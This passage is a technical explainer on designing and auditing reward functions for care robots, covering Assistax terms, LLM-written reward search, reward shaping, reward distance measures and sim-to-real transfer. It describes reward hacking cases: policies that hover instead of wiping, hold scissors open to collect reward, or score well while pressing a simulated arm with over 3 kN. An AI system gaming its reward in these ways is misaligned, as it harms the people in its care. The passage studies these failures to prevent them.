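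Several task terms use the same curve, g(x) = x·e^(−x), which peaks at about 0.37 when x = 1. Here d is a distance in metres, v a speed in metres per second and f a force in newtons. A condition in square brackets equals 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false.

| Term | Formula | Weight | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to target | exp(−d²/0.1) | 1 | Scratching, bathing, arm lifting |
| Scratching | [d < 0.1] · g(v/0.1) · g(f/3) | 4 | Scratching |
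| Wiping | Bonus for each newly wiped point | 3 | Bathing |
| Arm close to waist | 1 − tanh(d/0.1) | 10 | Arm lifting |
| Hook rotation | Alignment of hook and wrist | 0.1 | Arm lifting |
| Closeness to mouth | exp(−3d) | 2 | Feeding, tooth brushing |
| Spoon angle | Upright far away, tilted near the mouth | 1 | Feeding |
| Approach speed | exp(−(v − target speed)²/0.01) | 1 | Feeding |
| Contact force | g(f/1) | 1 | Feeding |
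| Brush alignment | Alignment · exp(−3d) | 1 | Tooth brushing |
| Brushing | [d < 0.05] · g(v/0.1) · g(f/1) | 1 | Tooth brushing |

For an itch, the scratching term is highest when the robot presses with 3 N while moving at 0.1 m/s. Even then, it adds only 4 × 0.37², or about 0.54, per step, while closeness adds up to 1. A robot that holds its tool on the itch without scratching can therefore collect almost two thirds of the available reward. No force term can fall below zero, so a robot that presses far too hard loses a bonus at worst.

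Hinckeldey and colleagues put the person's preferences into a second, optional reward. For force and speed, they set a preferred range. Anything inside it scores 1, and anything outside scores

exp(−(x − c)²/2w²)

where c is the middle of the range and w is half its width. The default ranges are 1.5 to 3.5 N and 0.06 to 0.14 m/s. A force of 3.5 N thus scores 1, a slightly higher force drops abruptly to 0.61, and 5 N scores 0.04. Each new contact after the first also costs a little, with a default weight of −0.03, to discourage poking.

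The preference components share a fixed budget B. With weights w_s for speed, w_f for force and w_a for efficient action, the force component can earn at most

B · w_f / (w_s + w_f + w_a)

Doubling all three weights changes nothing, because the weights only set how much a person minds one thing relative to another, such as force more than speed. To represent a person who minds everything more than usual, the engineer also has to change the overall scale. Hinckeldey and colleagues describe the budget as 40% to 50% of the maximum reward. Based on the maxima they report, preferences make up half of the combined total for scratching and bathing, but about 29% for feeding.

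As in Assistive Gym, the default numbers are not backed by data from people. They may also be inconsistent with each other. The tooth-brushing term is highest at 1 N, which is outside the default preferred range. If that range also applies to brushing, a robot that brushes with exactly the target force gets about a third of the force preference score.

### Tuning by trial and error

An engineer rarely gets such a function right at the first attempt. The usual procedure is a loop:

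1. Write a reward function, with terms and provisional weights.
2. Train a policy with it in the simulator.
3. Watch the policy at work and look at its success rate and at how much each term contributed.
4. Change a weight or a term, then train again.

Suppose the scratching robot rests its tool on the itch without scratching. The engineer might raise the scratching weight from 4 to 20, so that good scratching scores 2.7 per step and resting the tool still scores 1. If the next policy scratches but keeps losing contact, the engineer might penalise new contacts. Because each change responds to a fault somebody has noticed, this process misses faults the engineer did not think to look for.

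Experts commonly design rewards by trial and error, or at least they did before language models took over part of the job. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that all eight research teams who described their process had tuned their rewards this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward.

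Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for a simple task. A simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score is the number of steps it spends without hunger, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

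Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. One participant reasoned that being hungry and thirsty is worst (−1), being fed and not thirsty is best (1), and being hungry but not thirsty is fairly good (0.3). With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 each time. Most participants (83%) ranked states this way, by how good each one was. Only 30% remarked that the learner adds up rewards over time.

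The bathing reward in Assistax can lead to the same mistake. The robot earns up to 1 per step for being near the closest unwiped point and 3 for wiping a new one, and the episode ends once it has wiped all 52. Hovering 6 cm from the last point earns about 0.96 per step, which adds up to more than the final wipe would earn within five steps, and the robot can keep hovering until time runs out. A robot that strictly maximised this reward would therefore leave the last patch of skin unwashed, though this is inferred from the reward as described and has not been observed.

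### Over-fitting the reward

A reward can also work well only with the training set-up its designer used, meaning the learning algorithm, its settings and the environment. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if some alternative does worse in the tested set-ups but better across a wider range of them.

They trained learners on 5,196 different rewards for the grid task and ranked the rewards by the resulting scores. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the old and new rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). When they changed the algorithm, using 107 rewards that participants had written, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.25. In 30 repeated training runs, one reward produced about 139,000 steps without hunger under one algorithm and about 15,000 under another.

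The participants also overfit their rewards. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a version that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Validity also depended on the grid's layout, with 25 of the 30 final rewards valid when food and water lay in adjacent corners but only 14 when they lay in opposite corners.

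These percentages come from a toy grid and would be wrong to apply to robots that touch people, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the grid. A weight of 4 on scratching may have been chosen because it made one algorithm learn quickly in one simulator, in which case it is little evidence of how much scratching matters to anybody. Hinckeldey and colleagues searched 168 combinations of algorithm settings for each pairing of algorithm and task without the preference rewards, so their training settings primarily suit the task terms.

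They also tested how well a policy handles unfamiliar preferences by training the robot with five simulated people who gave speed the highest weight, then testing it with 625 others. Returns fell markedly, almost entirely because the robot adapted poorly to the new preferences. The test was deliberately hard, and the drop was much smaller when the training group was larger or more varied.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for planning with an imperfect reward function. The method treats the reward function the designer wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the training scenarios, infers a range of objectives that would explain it, and plans cautiously in new scenarios where those objectives differ. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's.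 An engineer could use it to check a reward function against a care recipient's judgements, though the paper warns that the measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

### Language models take over the loop

Programs can now run most of the loop of writing, testing and revising rewards. An important early example is Eureka, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes step by step. Eureka uses a language model to write each batch of rewards from the task description and the simulator's source code. It trains a policy with each reward and keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task. It then sends the language model a summary of how each reward term changed during training, and the model writes the next batch. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

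Later systems changed parts of this procedure. Text2Reward lets a person comment in ordinary language on videos of the robot. REvolve keeps several families of rewards and combines them, instead of refining only the best one. RDA replaces the task score with a vision-language model's assessment of images of the robot at work.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduced a benchmark called BIRD to find out which of these ideas help. It implements 14 published methods in one program and compares six of them on 21 tasks, including scratching, feeding, tooth brushing and arm lifting from Assistax. Most searches trained 40 policies, from eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, so the results might differ with another model.

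REvolve did best overall, falling behind RDA only on a set of humanoid walking and crawling tasks. None of the others was consistently better than the rest. The researchers also switched 30 design choices on one at a time, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
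- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

The test used nine tasks, none of them care tasks, from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a window, and from a set of simple simulated bodies. The first choice on the list cannot help in BIRD's Assistax runs, because there the program evaluates each policy only once, at the end of training.

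The researchers combined simple components like these into two new methods, ERA-U and ERA-S, after trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The two methods took the top two places in the overall ranking, even when the ranking excluded the tasks used to develop them. ERA-U does not use the benchmark score during its search.

The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own reward, ignoring differences that don't affect which policy is best. On Meta-World, this distance rose slightly over five rounds, and closeness did not predict the score (correlation −0.08). Search can therefore improve a policy without moving closer to the reward the benchmark's designers wrote. This gives engineers reason to be cautious about reusing the resulting weights on a physical robot.

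### A high score and three kilonewtons

To check whether high benchmark scores meant good behaviour, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips for how fully the robot completed the task. They also rated most of the clips for how natural the behaviour looked. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. The rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores was 0.78 on Meta-World but only 0.36 on Assistax. The Assistax estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.76.

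The score only partly explains the low figure. The raters gave the Assistax clips an average of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the benchmark gave them 0.24. The raters often could not tell from the camera's distance whether the tool was touching its target, and a robot arm in a plausible pose looks successful. An automated judge that works from images has the same difficulty. On the best policies, the scores from the vision-language model in this study were almost twice as far from the benchmark score as the human ratings were. Li and colleagues cite a test in which the best of 13 such judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at recognising whether a robot had succeeded, where guessing would give 0.5.

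Force is the clearest example of something that a video does not show. One policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the task reward even though at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kN, about the weight of a 300 kg load and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's preference reward, but the search was not optimizing that reward.

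This is unsurprising given the formulas. In an episode of 1,000 steps, staying on the target earns up to 1,000 points from closeness alone. A step at 3 kN loses at most the 0.54 points for good scratching, and the formulas don't penalize the force itself. If a gentle policy scored 900 and a violent one 905, a search that ranked by task reward would keep the violent one. Leaving the preference terms out of the tuned score has the same effect as giving them zero weight.

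Putting them back would only partly help. Under the default preference range, 10 N already scores practically zero, so 3,000 N scores no worse. A policy that pressed too hard all the time would lose much of its preference reward, but one that did so for a single step would lose only that step's share. The penalty in Assistive Gym looks better suited to such a blow. If it is proportional to force, 3,000 N near the target subtracts 150 points in one step, more than half of what the best robot earned on average in a whole scratching trial with a still person. But a robot can avoid every contact penalty, however heavy, by never touching the person. A hard limit on peak force removes the need to find a penalty weight that is neither too small nor too large. This policy would have failed the 35 N limit that He and colleagues set for the forearm in their bathing benchmark, since its peak force was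 more than 80 times as high.

The researchers found the 3 kN force by checking the forces the simulator recorded. Other faults don't show up in a simulator's records. The same movement might produce a quite different force on a soft human arm than on the rigid one in Assistax, and a physical robot might be unable to push that hard. The simulator also can't establish that people like 1.5 to 3.5 N on an itch, because a designer chose that range. More tuning would fit the policy more closely to the range without testing whether the range is right.

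## Checking which terms keep their meaning on a physical robot

Before relying on a tuned reward function on a physical robot, an engineer can check each term for two problems. The term may stop favouring the right behaviour because real bodies and objects move differently from the simulator's predictions, or it may refer to something the robot cannot measure. Researchers have proved theorems about when a reward still works after the physics changes, but an engineer has to audit a particular robot's sensors to find out what it can measure.

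### Bonuses that cancel out

Robots learn slowly when they earn a reward only for finishing a task, so engineers add bonuses for progress. Such a bonus can change which behaviour earns the most reward. The bathing robot in Assistax, for example, could earn more by hovering over the last patch of skin than by wiping it.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of bonus that avoids this problem, called potential-based shaping. The engineer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number, such as how close the washcloth is to the skin. For a step from state s to state s′ under action a, the robot receives

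F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The robot earns a bonus for moving closer and gives it back if it moves away. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because all the potentials in between cancel. Φ(s₀) depends only on where the robot starts, and γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing over a long run. If a run can end early, the engineer sets the potential to zero at the end. The bonuses then give no policy an advantage over another.

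If the engineer instead used that robot's closeness score as a potential, with γ = 0.99, the robot would earn the score once as it approached and then lose about 0.01 for every step it hovered.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two rewards equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential-based shaping:

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0

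Equivalent rewards have the same best policies from any starting point and under any physics. Adding a term that breaks this equivalence changes the best policies for at least some reward and some physics. A force penalty is such a term. It is meant to change behaviour, and the change depends on how much force each movement causes.

Shaping survives a change of physics only if s′ is the state that the robot actually reaches. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what happens when a reward looks only at the state and the action. The shaped reward then has the form

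r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

where T(s, a) is the next state according to the training physics. The simulator's prediction has become part of the reward. Suppose that in simulation a certain command raises a person's arm by 5 cm, so the reward credits that command with 5 cm of progress. On the physical robot, a stiff shoulder lets the arm rise by only 1 cm. The robot still collects credit for 5 cm and has a reason to go on pushing. If it measured the arm's height after each step, it would get credit for 1 cm.

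Errors in measuring Φ do little harm as long as the estimate used at the end of one step is reused at the start of the next. The estimates then cancel just as true values would, so the errors slow learning but leave the best policy unchanged. They stop cancelling if the software estimates Φ twice for the same moment and gets different answers. This could happen in contact tasks, where the robot's arm often blocks its camera, and the robot might then collect reward for losing sight of the person.

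### Rewards that depend only on the state

Software can infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations, but the demonstrations cannot distinguish the expert's reward from a shaped version of it. Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), tries to separate the two. One network learns to tell the expert's steps from the robot's, while the robot's policy trains to make them indistinguishable. Inside the first network, the score for a step has the form

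f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

so that h can absorb the shaping and g is left as the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that the learned reward matches the true one up to a constant, and so has the same best policies under any physics, on three conditions:

- The true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the current state.
- The learned reward reproduces the best policy under the training physics.
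- The training physics links all states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

Without links between groups of states, the learned reward could be too high by a different constant in each group, and the demonstrations would not reveal the error. Contact tasks probably have these links in most cases, because just before a touch, a slight change in movement can lead to either contact or a miss, which links the two outcomes.

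The requirement that the reward depend only on the state is harder to meet, because the state often omits force. Suppose the state contains only positions, and simulated skin pushes back with 1 N for every millimetre the tool sinks in. A learned penalty for sinking in more than 3 mm then works as a penalty for pressing with more than 3 N. If a real forearm pushes back with 4 N per millimetre, the same penalty allows up to 12 N. The theorem does not apply here, because the person minded force, which depends on the skin's stiffness as well as the tool's position. Adding measured force to the state would fix this.

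Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that only a reward that depends on the state alone can keep the same best policies however the physics changes. Shaping computed from the measured next state seems to be an exception, because Gleave and colleagues' equivalence result applies to it.

All the experiments were in simulation. In one, the researchers learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" with all its legs working. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and used the learned reward, which depended only on the state, to train a new policy. The ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130 on average over five runs. That was far better than the −59 scored by a policy copied from the healthy ant, but well below the 316 reached by training with the true reward.

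Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the physics stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running body, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An engineer often has several candidate rewards and wants to know whether their differences matter. Training a policy with each one and watching it is slow, and shows only how the policy behaves under the simulator's physics. Gleave and colleagues give an abstract example that fits care well. Suppose a resident prefers a steadying hand at the elbow to one at the waist, and prefers either to no support. A learned reward ranks the elbow first but ranks no support above a hand at the waist. In the simulator the robot always reaches the elbow, so its behaviour looks perfect. If a chair arm stops the physical robot from reaching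 the elbow, the robot leaves the resident unsupported.

Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, compares the rewards directly in two stages. It starts by removing the shaping from each reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the average that follows it by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards over a collection of transitions and converts it to a distance:

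D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used it to compare machine-written rewards with the benchmark's own.

A small distance limits how much an engineer can lose by training with the wrong reward. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for R_A and R_B, and G_A is the return measured with R_A, then

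G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of the reward. K is a number for which the collection of transitions, multiplied by K, covers everything the two policies do at any time step. The bound holds under any physics, which sounds like the guarantee an engineer needs for transfer, but it is very loose. Take γ = 0.99, a reward of size 1, and the best possible K, which is 1. If the two rewards correlate at 0.995, D is 0.05 and the bound allows a loss of 80. When a step earns between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is only 100.

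The condition on K is harder to meet in contact tasks. Suppose one reward subtracts 0.01 for every newton, and another does the same but only up to 20 N. If the collection comes from a simulator where no stroke exceeds 15 N, the two rewards are identical on it and the distance is zero. For a physical stroke of 45 N, the penalty is 0.45 under the first and 0.2 under the second. No value of K covers a force that never occurs in the collection, so the bound does not apply. An engineer could compute the distance again on transitions recorded from the robot. If two rewards are close in simulation but far apart on the recordings, tuning in simulation could not have resolved the difference between them.

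A large distance does not always matter. Gleave and colleagues point out that if actions have no effect on what happens next, all policies earn the same, whatever the distance. *STARC* (2023) adds the criticism that no EPIC-like measure is "sound", so a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

EPIC also has a problem with learned rewards. To remove the shaping, it pairs states at random, and many of the resulting transitions could never happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written formula still gives a sensible value there, but a neural network that has never seen anything similar may give any number at all. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the physics to draw next states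 that could plausibly follow:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ now comes from the model's predictions of what follows s, and S″ from its predictions of what follows s′. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD was much better than EPIC at predicting how well policies trained with learned rewards would perform.

DARD achieves this by giving up some of EPIC's independence from physics. Wulfe and colleagues recommend it for settings where the physics is unlikely to change much between learning and use, which often rules out a move from simulated to real contact. If its physics model comes from a simulator that makes skin too soft, DARD will compare rewards on touches that are too soft. A model fitted to the physical robot's recordings would be better, but the recordings have to be made first.

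### A weight that absorbs the simulator's error

These results concern the reward as a whole, while an engineer usually adjusts one weight at a time. In the earlier arm example, raising the force weight to offset a physics error made the robot too timid. In a second invented example, it stops the robot from helping at all. A robot can steady a standing person firmly or lightly, or do nothing. Its utility function is

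U = progress − w × force in newtons

and the engineer believes that light support is the right choice. At w = 0.5, the simulated robot prefers firm support, by 6 to 4. The engineer concludes that force counts too little and raises w to 1.1, which produces the desired behaviour.

| Action | Progress | Simulated force | Score in simulation | True force | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
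| Firm support | 10 | 8 N | 1.2 | 20 N | −12 |
| Light support | 6 | 4 N | 1.6 | 8 N | −2.8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 N | 0 | 0 N | 0 |

The simulator underestimates both forces. On the physical robot, a planner that works with the true forces scores both kinds of support below zero, so it does nothing, and a person who needed steadying could fall.

The original weight of 0.5 was right. With that weight and the true forces, firm support scores 0 and light support scores 2. The planner chooses light support for any weight between 1 and 1.5 in simulation, and between 0.33 and 0.75 on the robot. These ranges do not overlap, so every weight that produces the right choice in simulation makes the planner do nothing on the robot.

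A policy trained in the simulator with w = 1.1 would still give light support on the robot, because it no longer computes the utility function after training. The behaviour would look right, so the weight would seem well chosen. Somebody would notice the mistake only after using the same function in a planner or retraining with real forces.

It is safer to correct the simulator's force prediction than to adjust the weight of 1.1 to compensate. The simulator reports half the true force for light support and 40% of it for firm support, so the engineer could divide the weight by 2 or 2.5, giving 0.55 or 0.44. Both weights happen to work here, but there is no single correct factor, and another movement with a different error could need one that spoils these two choices. The total scores show only that something is wrong, so the engineer has to compare the terms separately to find that progress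 matches between the simulator and the robot but force does not.

### Auditing each term

The true forces in the example are easy to write in a table and harder to obtain from a robot. A simulator has the exact contact force and the exact position of the person's arm, and it can record whether a simulated resident swallowed a pill. An engineer can audit a physical robot's terms as follows:

1. Describe the quantity in plain words, with its unit and location. "Force" might mean force at the tool, force anywhere on the person, or pressure on the skin.
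2. Trace where the number comes from on the robot. It is sensed if an instrument measures the quantity itself, inferred if software estimates it from other measurements, and unavailable if neither is possible. Check also whether any part of the number is a simulator's prediction.
3. Measure the error against a better instrument or a human observer, under the conditions of use. A force sensor that is accurate with a dry tool may be less so with a wet cloth.
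4. Calculate how large an error would reverse a choice that matters.
5. Keep the term, replace it with something measurable, turn it into a hard limit, or give the decision to a person.

The following table applies the second and third steps to some typical care terms.

| Term | On the physical robot | Error to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Force at the tool | Sensed at the wrist | Drift, and the weight of the tool and cloth |
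| Force elsewhere on the person | Inferred from motor effort, or unavailable | Lightest contact the robot notices |
| Position of the person's arm | Inferred from cameras | Error when the robot blocks its own view |
| Skin already wiped | Inferred from the cloth's path and contact | Dry patches counted as wiped |
| Pill swallowed | Inferred from a dispenser, camera or reply | Missed doses overlooked, taken doses reported |
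| Pain or annoyance | Unavailable unless the person expresses it | Discomfort that the person does not express |

The engineer can use the fourth step to work out how accurate a sensor has to be. With w = 0.5 and the true forces, light support remains the best choice as long as the sensor's readings are between 2/3 and 1.5 times the true force. Below that range the robot switches to firm support, and above it the robot does nothing. A 20% error would not change this choice, though it could still matter for a hard limit.

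When a robot has to infer whether an event happened, its designers need to know how often it is wrong in each case. For example, a camera system might correctly recognise 95% of swallowed pills and 90% of pills that were not swallowed. If a resident takes nine doses out of ten, then in 100 doses the system would flag nine of the ten missed doses and four or five of the 90 taken, so about a third of its flags would be false. A robot that treated each flag as a fact would regularly report people to a nurse for missing pills they had taken. A planner can instead weight the consequences by the probability that the dose was missed, which is about two thirds in this example.

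An engineer can easily lose a term by accident when the robot cannot measure the quantity it depends on. If the robot has force sensing only in its wrist, contact at its elbow registers as zero force, and the utility function scores that contact as perfectly gentle. When the robot cannot estimate a quantity that matters, the engineer can limit something it does sense, such as speed near the person, or have the robot ask.

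### Reward models as substitute sensors

When many terms depend on camera images, developers can train a reward model to estimate success or progress directly from the images. RoboReward, a general-purpose reward model discussed in *TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), learns from large robot datasets that include failures and partly completed attempts. Without such examples, a model may learn to rate every video as a success. General-purpose models used to judge success still often get it wrong, as the test cited by Li and colleagues showed.

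A model cannot recover information that is missing from its images. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an automated judge scored clips whose camera angles hid the outcome. The researchers noticed the problem and re-rendered the clips only because people inspected them. The two human raters agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (correlation 0.83) but less well on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). On the Assistax care tasks, they were highly confident in only 47% of their naturalness ratings. A reward model trained on such labels would inherit that uncertainty.

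TwinBridge gets most of its labels from a simulator instead. Sun and colleagues built digital twins, simulated copies of particular physical scenes, for five laboratory tasks such as loading a tube into a centrifuge and using a pipette. The simulator supplies realistic images and the exact state behind each one, including contact, alignment and how deep the tube sits. A neural network learns to estimate task events and progress from these images and from a small number of real recordings in which people have marked the events. The researchers then freeze the network and use it to reward a physical robot while the robot keeps learning.

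The robot gets credit for each event once, in the required order, and for progress only when it beats its previous best. Pulling a tube out and pushing it back in earns nothing. The credit enters the reward as potential-based shaping, with the potential at step t equal to the accumulated credit C_t divided by γᵗ. Before the end of an episode, each step therefore earns a multiple of

γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t = (C_{t+1} − C_t)/γᵗ

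When the episode ends, the potential drops to zero, which cancels the shaping reward the robot has accumulated. The discounted shaping rewards then sum to exactly zero, so errors in the image network should affect how fast the robot learns but not which policy is best. The separate reward for the final outcome still has to be correct, because errors in it can change which policy is best.

Dense rewards made a large difference on the physical robot. Without a policy pretrained in simulation, TwinBridge averaged 92% success over the final ten attempts per task, while a similar method that rewarded only the outcome averaged 44%. With a pretrained policy, TwinBridge reached 98%, or 49 successes in 50 attempts, after at most 25 minutes of physical practice per task. People could take over during training, but the robot made these final attempts without help.

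The reward model's own accuracy figures are less informative than they look. Its event detection had an F1 score of 99.3%, which accounts for both missed events and false alarms, and its progress estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.889 with elapsed time. Sun and colleagues computed both figures from 50 recordings of successful attempts, which cannot show how the model responds when a tube slips or the robot skips a stage. A model that ignored the images and reported only elapsed time would have scored a perfect 1 on the progress measure. Sun and colleagues make a related point about another model, noting that a task need not advance in proportion to time when a movement pauses.

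In care work, the method would be most useful for events that a simulator can define and a camera can see, such as a sleeve passing the elbow. The five tasks involve laboratory objects, and the image network estimates events and progress but not the force on a person's skin.

### Testing generated rewards on recorded movements

An engineer can also test a written reward on recordings from a physical robot, without letting the robot act on it. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, did this for rewards that a language model wrote in a single pass. They had first run 4,200 simulated training runs with different reward weights to learn which quantities contribute to success. They gave the language model the results as a graph of causes and effects, and told it to give zero weight to any quantity with no path to success in the graph, so as to exclude terms that merely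 sound relevant. In an earlier simulated task, for example, a reward for how far a pair of scissors was open led the robot to hold them slightly open and keep collecting reward.

In the physical test, people remotely operated a robot to pick up a cube, lift a pot and open scissors. For each task, the researchers recorded 25 successes and 25 failures, giving 625 success-failure pairs. They computed the average reward per time step for each recording, then the share of pairs in which the success scored higher. This share is the area under the curve (AUC), where 50% is chance.

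| Task | Rewards written with the causal graph | Rewards written without it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 99.6% | 62.5% |
| Lifting a pot | 95.3% | 47.9% |
| Opening scissors | 94.5% | 51.3% |
| Average | 96.5% | 53.9% |

This is good evidence that the better rewards detect success in real movement data, and that the first reward a language model writes often does not. The test is also safe and needs few resources. CARD, one of the reward-writing methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, uses a similar check in simulation to choose which rewards to train with.

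Yang and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of the rewards alone, and they did not train a policy with these rewards on the physical robot. Training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest, including behaviour no human operator would produce. If one of the 25 failed recordings scored higher than all 25 successes, the AUC could still be 96%, because only 25 of the 625 pairs would be in the wrong order. Training with that reward might then push the robot towards that failure.

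The test also never compares one success with another. A robot that lifts a person's arm gently and one that wrenches it upwards both succeed, and the AUC is the same whichever one the reward scores higher. Averaging over time makes brief harm hard to see in the scores themselves. With a penalty of 0.01 per newton, a single-step blow of 100 N lowers the average over 500 steps by only 0.002. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it is weak evidence that the weights are right. In the support example, a reward with w = 1.1 could separate successful from failed attempts at light support well and still make a planner do nothing.

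An engineer working on care could add recordings to the test in which the robot completes the task but handles an instrumented dummy roughly, and require the reward to rank these below gentle successes. Rewards generated by this method would need further work first. Washing someone with a wet cloth, for example, involves the behaviour of fluids and the constraints of deformable objects. Yang and colleagues state that their graph includes neither, and that it can only support reasoning about the quantities it contains.

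## Moving the trained behaviour to hardware

A policy can fail on the robot even when its reward ranks recorded movements correctly, because the policy also learns from the simulator's physics. In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy, which are making the simulator more accurate and training the policy to tolerate the errors that remain. They recommend doing both, testing the policy on the robot, adjusting the simulator to match the results, and then training again. Each method also places requirements on the utility function, some of which are easy to overlook.

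### Measuring the robot

Engineers can improve a simulator by measuring the robot's physical parameters and copying them into the simulator, a process called system identification. Bargellini, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) did this for a Franka Panda, a seven-joint arm, in *Enhancing Sim2Real Transfer for Torque-Controlled Robots through Real2Sim Dynamics Estimation*. They slowly raised the torque on each joint until it moved, which took between 0.23 and 0.88 newton-metres (Nm). One joint needed 0.44 Nm in one direction and 0.67 Nm in the other.

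A genetic algorithm then estimated inertia and the friction of moving joints. It simulated many candidate sets of parameters p, kept the best, altered them at random and repeated the process. The best set was the one with the lowest error

E(p) = Σₜ ‖y_sim(t, p) − y_real(t)‖

where y_sim and y_real are the simulated and recorded joint movements at time t. The parameter that scales friction in the first joint rose from 0.55 to 3.40. A policy trained in the corrected simulator consistently brought the real arm's hand close to its target. The task was to reach a point in free space, so the result says little about touching a person.

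The error E is a kind of utility function because it ranks simulators. It measures only movement, so a simulator can reproduce a robot's movements well while getting the robot's forces wrong. If the reward penalises force, the engineer should also compare simulated and measured forces before trusting the simulator.

Adjusting parameters cannot fix every simulator error. If the simulator treats a forearm as rigid, for example, changing the friction setting will not make it soft. Engineers can instead train a neural network on the differences between simulated and recorded movements, and use it to correct the simulator's predictions.

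### Modelling delays and motors

In most simulators, a motor produces the requested torque instantly. Real motors lag, and manufacturers often add filters and protective limits that the engineer cannot see. Aljalbout and colleagues also point out that a battery's voltage drops under load, which reduces the torque available for a sudden movement.

A delay can add a lot of force when a robot touches someone. Suppose a hand moving towards a forearm at 0.2 m/s takes 50 milliseconds to respond to a stop command. It travels another 10 mm in that time. If the forearm pushes back with 4 N per millimetre, as in the earlier example, the delay adds 40 N. A policy trained with a force penalty in a simulator without delays cannot learn to allow for this, because the extra force never occurs there. The engineer can measure the delay and simulate it, or make the robot move more slowly near people.

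### Randomising the physics

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physical settings between training runs, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. Training then maximises an average over those conditions:

max over π of E_ξ[J_ξ(π)]

Here ξ is one set of physical settings, such as friction and mass, and J_ξ(π) is the return of policy π under those settings. Bargellini and colleagues varied friction by ±10% and inertia by ±5% around the measured values. Larger variations made training unstable, and smaller ones produced a policy that generalised less well.

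Because training averages over the settings, the spacing of the utility function's scores matters again. In the earlier arm example, the slow action scored 4, and the fast one scored 6 when it met 20 N of force and 1 when it met 45 N. Suppose the fast action meets 20 N in nine out of ten simulated settings and 45 N in the tenth. Its average score is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so training favours it, even though it presses with 45 N a tenth of the time. For the slow action to score higher on average, the designer would have to subtract more than 15 extra points whenever the force passed 35 N, or else impose a hard limit on force.

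A policy can avoid part of this trade-off by using a network trained to infer the current physical conditions from the robot's recent movements. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one such method, called rapid motor adaptation. A robot trained this way could start fast and slow down when it detected resistance, as long as the first contact was already gentle enough.

### Penalising effort and jerky motion

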